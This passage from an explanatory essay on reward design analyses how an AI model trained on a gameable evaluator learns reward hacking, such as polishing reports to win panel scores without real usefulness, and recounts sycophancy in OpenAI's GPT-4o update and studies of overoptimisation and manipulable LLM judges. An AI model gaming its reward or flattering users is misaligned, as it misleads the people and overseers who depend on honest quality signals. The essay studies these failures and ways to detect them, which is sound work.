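where w is the weight on the panel's score and k is how much a unit of influence raises that score, compared with a unit of real usefulness. Training can move the assistant only a limited distance, so a² + b² + m² = 1.

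The assistant earns the most reward by moving in proportion to what each direction pays, which is 1 for accuracy, w for usefulness and wk for influence. To fit within the limit, each movement has to be divided by √(1 + w²(1 + k²)). Putting these movements into the formula for true value gives

value = (1 + w(1 − dk)) / √(1 + w²(1 + k²)).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

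w* = (1 − dk) / (1 + k²).

The numerator of this fraction is the usefulness that the panel's score encourages, minus the harm from the influence that comes with it. Once dk reaches 1, the harm cancels the benefit, and the best weight is zero. The denominator accounts for movement that training wastes on influence instead of accuracy or usefulness.

| Influence per unit (k) | Harm per unit (d) | Best weight | Value at best weight | Value at w = 1 | Value without the panel |
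|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

With k = 1 and d = 0.5, the panel is useful at a weight of 0.25, but at full weight the developer would do better to ignore it. At full weight, the assistant moves 0.58 in each direction. It gains 0.58 in both accuracy and usefulness and loses 0.29 to the harm from influence, for a total of 0.87. Without the panel, it would have moved only toward accuracy, for a total of 1. The panel stops being worth including at a weight of about 0.57.

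Full weight can be worse than none even when influence is harmless (d = 0). This happens when k is above about 1.41, because the assistant uses so much of its limited movement on polish.

The best weight depends on the limit on movement away from the starting model. In practice, the developer usually sets a penalty on movement, so more reward leads to more movement. If movement does no harm in itself, true value rises with w as long as dk is below 1, and the formula no longer gives a reason to avoid high weights. But if movement damages the model, for example by making its text less coherent, and the penalty matches that damage, the best weight is still w*. The case for a moderate weight is therefore strongest when the developer has reason to limit how far training goes.

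Assuming that movement is equally easy in all three directions is also generous, because an assistant that already writes smoothly can probably add polish more easily than usefulness. If adding polish uses half as much of the limit as moving the same distance in either of the other two directions, then with k = 1 and d = 0.5 the best weight falls from 0.25 to zero.

The model also assumes that each direction becomes harder to move in as the assistant goes further. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) instead studies a system with a budget that it can spend at a constant rate. In that framework the designer can reward only coarse features of an output, and some outputs then cannot be obtained with any reward that never falls when all the features improve. The panel's score is a coarse feature because it mixes usefulness and polish.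 With a constant-rate budget and k above 1, the assistant can score higher by replacing every unit of usefulness with a unit of polish, so no weight on the panel produces any usefulness. If k is below 1, the assistant produces no polish. Real training is probably between this all-or-nothing result and the smooth trade-off in the table.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan mainly study combining the outputs of several copies of a model. Each copy has its own reward, which they treat as specified by the designer through a prompt. They prove that combining copies can produce outputs that no single reward can. This approach is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about splitting jobs, but it requires a designer who knows how to combine the outputs.

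Splitting the weight among several panels can also help. Suppose two panels recognise the same usefulness but have different weaknesses, one for polished prose and the other for long lists of references, and each gets half the weight. In the table's row for k = 1 and d = 0, splitting raises the best total weight from 0.5 to 0.67 and true value from 1.22 to 1.29, because exploiting two weaknesses a little uses less of the limit than exploiting one heavily. In this model, splitting doesn't help if both panels have a weakness for polished prose, or if dk is 1 or more.

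The panels need not get equal weights. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image quality, ranks reward models (models trained to score outputs as people would) by how accurately they predict people's preferences in two existing datasets. It hypothesises that the less accurate ones are easier to exploit, because training can amplify superficial features that they score highly. This would be a reason to give them less weight. But accuracy on ordinary images doesn't measure k, which depends on the outputs that training produces.

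### Rewards that leave something out

In the table, a bad weight does only limited damage, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which training on an incomplete reward must eventually leave the person who set it worse off. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The person gives a robot a reward that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases that reward as much as it can.

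Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the reward omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, and score higher.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. If the feasible states that the person values at or above some level form a closed and bounded set, one of them earns the highest reward in the set. The robot can earn a still higher reward by sacrificing more of an omitted attribute and using the freed resources. A robot that keeps raising its reward must therefore end up outside the set, where the person's value is below the chosen level. The same argument applies to any level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the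 set for some level is not closed and bounded, there is an incomplete reward that the robot can maximise along some path while the person's value keeps returning to at least that level.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True value is the sum of four attributes the designer cares about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 16. As training shifts resources to revenue and engagement, true value rises to 20, with 5 units of each attribute. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach their maximum and diversity and well-being reach zero.

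The designer ends up modestly worse off than at the start. In this example, pushing diversity below zero would free no resources, because the square of a negative number also counts toward the limit. Losses can be unlimited only if some attributes can keep getting worse and free more resources as they do. That seems plausible for some side effects of powerful systems, but less so for an assistant that writes reports of a fixed length and whose developer limits how far it can move from its starting policy.

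The example also suggests when to change the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of resources. At the start, revenue and engagement have much higher sensitivities than diversity and well-being, so rewarding only the first two is a good idea. At 5 units each, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a designer rewards the most sensitive attributes and updates the choice often enough, true value rises at each step until the sensitivities become too equal to choose between.

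This result assumes the robot doesn't waste resources. If it might wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in reward, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to know which attributes matter most at each stage, which for the research assistant would mean repeating the two-day assessments during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider another remedy, in which the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in reward is a gain in true value. The KL penalty is a crude version of this, because it restricts good and bad changes alike.

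### Whether under-investment is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026) claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any optimised system will put too little effort into the dimensions of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They assume that the system divides a fixed budget of effort among all the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each, and that it behaves as if it cared partly about the evaluation and partly about true value. If the two parts are equal, each dimension counts for half of its true importance, plus half of its weight in the reward if the evaluation covers it.

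The proof compares this with the ideal division of effort. Relative to their true importance, the uncovered dimensions always count for less than the covered ones. If an uncovered dimension got at least its ideal share of effort, every covered dimension would get more than its ideal share, and the total would exceed the budget. So each uncovered dimension gets less than its ideal share.

This argument is sound for a reward that ignores some dimensions entirely. Wang and Huang also apply it to any evaluation that returns fewer numbers than there are dimensions of quality, and that doesn't follow. Suppose quality consists of accuracy and usefulness, and a grader returns only their sum, so K is 1 and N is 2. If the sum is the true value, a system that maximises the score will still divide its effort ideally between the two. Wang and Huang object that a single overall score loses most of the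 information about quality. It does, but a score can give the right incentives without showing which dimension was good, as long as it rises and falls with true value.

No available score equals true value, so some distortion is still likely. As in Baker's work, its size depends on how closely the actions that raise the score match those that raise true value, which can't be determined by counting the dimensions the score covers. Wang and Huang note that effort on a covered dimension can improve an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes a report both more accurate and more coherent, though they expect some under-investment to remain.

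They also propose a distortion index that developers could calculate before deployment. For each dimension, it divides the importance the system acts on by the true importance. They say that a covered dimension gets more than its ideal effort whenever its weight in the reward exceeds its true importance. This is wrong when dimensions compete for a fixed budget. For example, suppose three dimensions are equally important, but two have reward weights of 1.1 and 10 and the third is outside the evaluation. Suppose also that the system cares equally about reward and true value, and that quality is the square root of effort. Each dimension should ideally get a third of the effort, but the one with a weight of 10 takes about 96%, leaving only 3.5% for the one with a weight of 1.1. The index can still rank equally important dimensions by the effort they will get, but it doesn't show which ones will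 get too little.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as systems gain tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and each pair of tools may add another, because the system has to use one tool's output correctly in the other. If every pair matters, there are 55 dimensions with 10 tools and 820 with 40. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 24% with 40. This trend is a good reason to distrust graders that check each tool separately. But many of the pairs may matter very little, and a test of the final result can cover many pairs at once.

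Every dimension in Wang and Huang's model has some value, so the model can't represent influence over the signal. In the three-direction model, adding the panel improves coverage by bringing usefulness into the reward, but at k = 1 and d = 0.5, giving the panel full weight still reduces true value from 1.00 to 0.87. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will start to degrade its evaluation, for example by producing outputs that are harder to assess. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this. If they are right, k may rise as the assistant becomes more capable, and with d = 0.5, an increase in k from 1 to 2 would reduce the best weight from 0.25 to zero.

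### When the designer moves first

In all of these models, the principal can predict how the agent will respond and choose the reward accordingly. Wang and colleagues, whose political example showed how the KL penalty limits a reward's effect, formalize this as a game. The designer of the reward moves first, and the language model responds with the best policy under the penalty. The designer knows how much the user values each response, but may give the training procedure rewards that differ from those values, as long as every reward lies between zero and a maximum.

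The best reward provably uses a threshold. Responses the user values above the threshold get the maximum reward, and those below it get nothing. The threshold differs between prompts and always equals the average value the user gets from the trained model.

For example, suppose a model gives responses worth 1, 2 and 3 to the user with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 1.5. The maximum reward is 2 and the penalty β is 1. Rewarding the three responses with 0, 1 and 2 respectively raises the user's average to 2.06. Giving the maximum reward to both of the better responses raises it to only 2.04. Giving it only to the response worth 3 produces the highest average, 2.08, and is the threshold solution because 2.08 lies between 2 and 3. The response worth 2 then gets no reward, though it is better than what the model usually produced before training.

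The maximum reward acts similarly to a weight. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence from the starting policy is at most proportional to the maximum reward divided by β, so a lower maximum keeps the model closer to where it started. When they applied thresholds to models during text generation, without retraining them, the method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average, as judged by GPT-4.

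The threshold is best only if the designer's estimate of the user's values is right. If the panel's scores replace that estimate, the threshold could make influence more rewarding. The panel gave 0.80 to report B, which dealt with the council's real problem, and 0.70 to report C, the polished list of facts. With a threshold of 0.60, both would earn the maximum. A signal that the system can influence probably needs a low maximum and a gradual scale instead, at least until the developer knows how large k is.

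### Estimating influence by varying the weight

A developer can test directly for a suspected form of influence. For example, an editor could improve the prose of 100 reports without changing their content, and each panel member could score either the original or the edited version of each report, chosen at random. The difference in scores would show how much the panel rewards better prose. But the test covers only the kind of influence the developer has thought of, and the system may learn another during training.

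Varying the weight across training runs accounts for any way of influencing the signal that training finds. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) develops this approach for a principal who doesn't know how much each of an agent's tasks is worth. The principal sees a noisy signal of the effort on each task, and later sees the benefit. Predicting the benefit directly from the signals underestimates the value of effort, because noise in the signals weakens their relationship with the benefit. With a single task, if the noise varies as much as the effort does, the estimate is half the true value.

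Zuo's solution is to pay the agent according to randomly chosen contracts and use the contract as an instrument, which is something that changes the agent's behaviour but is unrelated to the errors in measuring it. With one task, the principal divides the contract's effect on the benefit by its effect on the signal, and the noise averages out of both. With more tasks, the principal needs enough variety in the contracts to separate their effects. In one version, the principal first tries random contracts, then settles on the one that is best according to the estimates.

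Zuo assumes that the signals are right on average, so influence is not part of the model. The idea still works in the three-direction model. The developer trains several copies of the assistant with randomly assigned weights on the panel's score, then has the two-day assessment team judge a sample of reports from each. For a small change in the weight,

change in true value ÷ change in panel score = w* − w,

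so the ratio shows directly how far the current weight is from the best one. The developer doesn't need to know k or d.

With k = 1 and d = 0.5, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 increases true value by 0.040 and the panel's score by 0.198. Dividing the first change by the second gives 0.20, and adding the average weight of 0.05 gives the correct best weight, 0.25. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 increases the panel's score by 0.043 but reduces true value by 0.030. The ratio is now −0.70, and adding the average weight of 0.95 again gives 0.25. Even if the model's formulas are wrong, a negative ratio is a good reason to reduce the weight, because the panel's score is rising while true value falls.

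Estimating k and d separately requires more trust in the model. The gain in the panel's score over the starting policy, divided by the gain in accuracy, should be w(1 + k²). If this ratio is 1 at a weight of 0.5, then k is 1. The gain in true value divided by the gain in accuracy should be 1 + w(1 − dk), so a ratio of 1.25 at the same weight means that d is 0.5. These estimates will be wrong if polish is easier to increase than usefulness, but the formula for w* − w will still hold.

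Random assignment is important because developers often change several things at once. If the runs with a higher weight also use newer data, the developer can't tell which change improved the reports. The panel should not know the weight, because evaluators who know their scores have a large effect may score differently, which would make the weight an invalid instrument.

The main obstacle is the number of runs required. Suppose average true value varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, including errors in the assessment. The developer would then need about 13 runs at each weight to detect the increase of 0.040 at two standard errors. Comparing weights that are further apart takes fewer runs but gives a less exact estimate, because the formula applies to small changes.

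If training followed the KL formula exactly, the developer could estimate the effect of a small increase in the weight from one set of the current model's reports, without training more models. The effect would equal the covariance between the panel's score and true value among reports on the same question, divided by β. But this estimate may miss rare exploits that real training would find and reinforce, and those are a large part of the reason for doing separate runs.

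A developer could reduce the cost by experimenting on small models. But a larger model may be better at influencing the panel, so a weight that was safe for the small model may be too high for the large one. A sensible precaution is to start the large model below the estimated best weight and repeat the comparison with a few full-size runs. In the three-direction model, a weight that is somewhat too low loses only part of the panel's benefit, while one that is far too high can leave the developer worse off than with no panel.

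## How rewarding a signal makes it less informative

The weight on the panel's score affects both what the research assistant writes and how much the developer can learn from the score. If the assistant has never trained on the panel's opinions, a high score is fairly good evidence of a useful report. Once training rewards high scores, some reports score well because they are useful and others because the assistant has learned what the panel likes, and the developer can't tell them apart from the score alone. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

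### A model of a score that people game

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to estimate someone's real quality from a score. Their examples include search engines that rank websites and colleges that admit students on test results. The observed score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is real quality, γ is skill at gaming, m is how manipulable the score is, and β is the weight that the decision-maker gives the score. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If the decision-maker ignores the score, nobody games it and x equals real quality. As the weight rises, people game the score more, and those with more skill at gaming gain more from it.

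For the research assistant, each report can take the place of a person. Real quality is then the score the report would have earned if the assistant had not tried to please the panel, and γ is how easy it is to write impressively about the report's subject.

The decision-maker's estimate is β times the score, plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. Gaming therefore does no damage if it adds the same amount to every score. Differences in γ make the score less informative, because a report that scores 8 may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6 and have gained two points from polish.

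Suppose that m and both variances are 1, and that quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated. The average squared error of the estimate, or loss, is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The (1 − β)² term is the error from discounting real differences in quality. The β⁴ term is the error from gaming. It grows quickly because a higher weight both causes more gaming and gives the gamed score more influence on the estimate. If m is 2, this term is 4β⁴.

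| Policy | Weight (m = 1) | Loss (m = 1) | Weight (m = 2) | Loss (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight matches the data | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

To re-estimate the weight, the decision-maker collects scores under the current weight, β, finds out the real quality behind a sample of them, and calculates the weight that would have predicted quality best. With m = 1, this new weight is 1/(1 + β²). If the decision-maker starts with full trust, the weight goes from 1 to 0.50, then 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point, because re-estimating from data collected at a weight of 0.68 gives 0.68 again.

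A weight below the fixed point does better because the loss combines the error that would remain even if the decision-maker used the scores as well as possible with the error from using them badly. At the fixed point, the first error is 0.32 and the second is zero. At a weight of 0.59, they are 0.26 and 0.03. The second error is at its minimum at the fixed point, so lowering the weight slightly adds almost nothing to it, while the reduction in gaming immediately makes the scores more informative.

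### Why the better weight looks too low

When the decision-maker commits to a weight of 0.59, there is less gaming and the scores are more reliable, so data collected at that weight make 0.74 look like the best choice. Raising the weight to 0.74 would reduce the loss from 0.29 to 0.26 if behaviour stayed the same, but people respond by gaming more, and the loss rises to 0.37.

Developers who refit a reward model after every round of training can make the same mistake. They collect judgements of the latest outputs, estimate how well each signal predicts them, and update the reward. Each refit finds the best weight for the assistant's current behaviour but ignores how the new weight will change that behaviour. A developer who had chosen a suitably low weight for the panel would see evidence after the next round that it should be higher.

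Refitting still helps. In the example with m = 1, it removes about two thirds of the loss from full trust, and commitment removes only another 0.03. Frankel and Kartik prove that if quality and gaming skill are uncorrelated, the best weight is always between about 79% and 100% of the fixed point. Under that assumption, a reasonable rule would be to refit until the weight settles, reduce it by up to a fifth, and keep it there even if the next refit would raise it. Commitment can help far more when the reports that gain most from gaming are also the worst ones. Frankel and Kartik give an extreme case in which the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the score, while the best committed weight gives nearly perfect estimates.

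Their result assumes that the decision-maker wants only an accurate estimate and that gaming produces nothing useful. If the decision-maker also values the skill behind gaming, the result can reverse. With m = 1 and no correlation, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the decision-maker wants to predict. The result can also reverse if the decision-maker wants to encourage higher scores for their own sake, as when studying for a test teaches students something.

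A training reward exists mainly to improve behaviour, so 0.59 isn't a recommended weight for the panel in the assistant's reward. The best weight under a fixed training budget depends on how the assistant uses its limited movement, which this model leaves out. The model fits better when the developer also uses the panel's scores as information, for example to choose the better of two versions or to check whether the assistant has improved since last month.

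### Several signals, some easier to game

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) extends the problem to several features, such as the credit history and current borrowing that go into a credit score. A person can distort each feature by spending effort or money. The best scoring rule gives less weight to some features, to discourage distortion, and more weight to others, to keep the score right on average. Under a simplifying assumption about the errors, Ball finds that a feature should lose more weight if people differ more in their ability to distort it, or if it is more informative about quality. The second result presumably holds because an informative feature would otherwise get a high weight and attract a lot of distortion.

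Suppose the assistant's developer has two panels, generalists with weight g and specialists with weight s. Each panel's score equals real usefulness plus independent noise, and usefulness and both noises have a variance of 1. Nobody can game the specialists, but gaming adds an error with a standard deviation of 3g to the generalists' score. The loss is (1 − g − s)² + g² + s² + 9g⁴.

| Approach | Weight on generalists | Weight on specialists | Loss |
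|---|---|---|---|
| Use the weights that would be best without gaming | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.444 |
| Refit both weights until they match the data | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.377 |
| Publish only a combined score | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.374 |
| Commit to a decision rule | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.374 |

The row for a combined score is Ball's main case. An intermediary chooses how to combine the features, and the decision maker sees only the total. The decision maker would like to rely more on the generalists, whose scores now contain less gaming, but can't separate their scores from the specialists'. Hiding the components therefore has much of the effect of a commitment. A developer could copy this arrangement by having one team fix the formula and showing only the combined score to the team that compares versions. In this example, most of the improvement comes from taking gaming into account at all, and the choice among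 the last three rows matters little.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a real system can train on a learned signal before true value falls, which Frankel and Kartik's model can't show. The experiments used language models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

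They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: D × (A − B·D)
- reinforcement learning: D × (A − B·log D)

where A and B depend on the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising.

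For example, if A is 1 and B is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when D is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 60,000 answers raises D to 3.2 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt before testing it at 60,000, so the formula's fit at 60,000 was a prediction.

Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting policy than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for the other. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao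 and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also used their formula to estimate the value of refitting the proxy. If training covers the same distance in k rounds, each with a new proxy, the final gold score rises by B·D·log k. This estimate assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they had not tested. It also counts refitting only as a benefit, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model a developer who keeps refitting ends up with too high a weight. The two results are compatible because a new proxy corrects errors on new kinds of output, and the developer can decide separately how much to rely on it.

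Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Graders are known to favour longer answers, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

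### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but could not describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a simple limit. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data give no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average, so gains grow very slowly as the data increase.

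If the panel has compared 5,000 pairs of responses and 1% of responses are relevant to any one question, the data-dependent part of the limit is 4.6. The maximum gain is then 3.0σ. KL divergence beyond 4.6 can't raise that maximum and may lead to over-optimisation. With 50,000 pairs, the data-dependent part rises to 6.9 and the maximum gain to 3.7σ. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the maximum gain by about 22%.

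Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The square root did fit better than log M for the larger proxies.

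Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a calculated reweighting of sampled answers in their tests, and left full policy training and human preferences to future work. They used the gold score to find each proxy's best stopping point. The research assistant's developer has no gold model, so it would have to find that point with trusted assessments.

### When Goodhart's law is harmless

A signal can become less informative without training on it doing any harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric as the goal plus an error, and represent optimisation by looking only at outcomes whose metric exceeds some threshold. As the threshold rises, they distinguish four results:

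- **No Goodhart effect:** the metric stays correlated with the goal, and the goal goes to its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation goes to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the goal goes to its minimum.

They prove that the benign case occurs when the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error is independent, with a variance of 0.5. The correlation between metric and goal is 0.82 across all outcomes, but only about 0.3 among outcomes with a metric above 5. The average value of the goal, however, rises from 0 across all outcomes to about 3.5 in that group. Selecting on the metric was clearly worthwhile, even though it ranks the top outcomes poorly.

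The strong case can occur when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors also tend to come with low values of the goal. The goal averages 1 across all outcomes, but with one choice of parameters it averages about 0.0025 among outcomes whose metric exceeds 20, because nearly all of those have huge errors. Earlier work assumed that the goal and the error were independent, and found only the weak case when the error had a heavy tail and the goal had a light one. Whether the strong case occurs therefore depends on how the goal and the error are related, as well as on the error's tail.

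This helps explain the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. They point out that if the proxy score were just the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long answers when the proxy had learned to associate length with quality.

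For the research assistant, ordinary disagreement among the panel's experts is probably close to the benign case. An exploit is more like the strong case, because a few reports get very high scores for reasons that are unrelated to their usefulness or even reduce it. Capping the score limits how extreme the errors can be, but it doesn't help much if exploits reach the cap more easily than honest reports do.

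### Metrics that agree with people but are easy to game

Developers usually choose an automatic grader by how well it agrees with human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this agreement statistical alignment and distinguish it from strategic alignment. A metric is strategically aligned if it penalises text that has lost information and doesn't reward changes that add no information.

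The researchers tested metrics that score a peer review, summary or answer to a question by comparing it with a reference text on the same task. To test the metrics on degraded texts, they deleted every other sentence, for example, or rewrote a review from the paper's abstract alone. To test the metrics against manipulation, they rephrased texts, added empty filler, or made opinions more positive or more extreme.

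LLM judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. Across four judge models, manipulation significantly raised the average score in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. Some judges also rewarded superficial answers. On one set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from weak context more than a standard deviation above the originals.

The most robust metric in the study breaks the reference into separate claims, uses an LLM to check whether the text supports each one, and subtracts the text's support for claims from an unrelated reference. Generic praise or filler tends to support both sets of claims equally, so it scores low. None of the 30 manipulation tests significantly raised this metric's scores, and it missed only 3 of 37 degradations. The robustness came from the design, since the underlying model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 20 of those 30 tests when it judged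 texts directly.

The robust metric had lower correlations with human ratings, ranging from 0.20 to 0.47 on four datasets, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the LLM judges. A developer who chose on correlation alone would generally have picked a judge that is easy to game.

The perfect score on manipulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Xu and colleagues applied only a fixed list of changes. They point out that a model training against a metric may discover others. The theory behind the metric guarantees robustness only up to the error in the LLM's judgements, which may be large on unfamiliar text. The method also needs a good reference, and an expert would have to write one for a report on the council's bus depot.

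### Signs of over-optimisation

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is that the signal keeps rising while scores on a trusted sample do not. Suppose the developer trains the research assistant using a model of the panel's scores as the reward. At several points during training, the two-day assessment team scores 300 randomly chosen reports, each from 0 to 1. The figures are invented.

| Training step | Modelled panel score | Trusted score | Gap |
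|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The gap at step 200 is no reason to stop, because the trusted score is still rising and some gap is normal whenever training favours reports whose scores are too high by chance. By step 300, the panel score has risen by another 0.07 with no detectable benefit. By step 400, the reports seem to be getting worse, with the trusted score down from 0.60 to 0.57. If trusted scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two samples of 300 has a standard error of about 0.016, so this fall is just short of two standard errors. A developer who waits for statistical proof of a decline will usually have trained too long. It is more sensible to stop when the trusted score levels off and go back to the version from step 200.

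A falling correlation between the two scores is a less reliable warning, since it also happens in the benign case. The slope is more useful. It is the average difference in trusted score between two reports whose panel scores are one point apart. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve case, selecting high scorers reduces the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged. In Frankel and Kartik's model with m = 1, gaming reduces the slope from 1 when the score has no weight to 0.74 at a weight of 0.59 and 0.50 at full weight. A falling slope therefore suggests that the assistant is gaming the panel, even if the average trusted score hasn't yet dropped.

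These checks work only if the trusted sample is a held-back signal and the assessors don't share the panel's weaknesses. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiments. They defined the gold score as the truth, so they could not detect answers that merely looked right to the people who supplied the labels. If the two-day team also likes polished prose, both columns of scores will rise while the council gets worse advice. Following up with councils a year later would catch some of these failures, but too late to stop that training run.

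## Rewarding the judgement of outside evaluators

The developer of the research assistant wants an outside evaluator because it can notice things that the accuracy check misses. But every evaluator also misses things, and training can teach the assistant to exploit those gaps. This is easier if the assistant has information about who is judging it. Users, paid raters, AI judges and third-party testers see different things, and the assistant has more information about some of them than others, so rewarding their judgements leads to different faults.

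### Users and the GPT-4o update

The council official knows what the council can afford, what they meant by the question, and whether the report made sense, none of which the accuracy check covers. But the official rates the report within minutes, before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. The official's question can also show the assistant which recommendation is likely to earn a thumbs-up, for example by mentioning how keen the mayor is on electric buses.

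In May 2025, OpenAI explained how rewarding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The company trains the model on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. For the April update, it developed several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs ratings and better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, so OpenAI combined them. The ratings are often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

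User ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Adding a reward term based on them can weaken the primary reward signal, as OpenAI believes happened here, even if that signal's weight stays the same. Training can change the model only by a limited amount, and some of that change then goes towards pleasing users. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

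It isn't clear how much of this came from the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the combined changes may have contributed. It reports neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the new term. The case is therefore good evidence that a plausible set of changes can upset the balance of a reward, but weaker evidence about user ratings on their own.

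OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem for different reasons. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its ongoing research on related issues, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. Expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The A/B test that led OpenAI to launch relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data the company had just added to the reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings.

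Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

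In an earlier post, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with answers that people soon regret. It would help less in the bus depot case, because the official could stay satisfied for years with advice that wasted the council's money.

### Finding the users who reward bad behaviour

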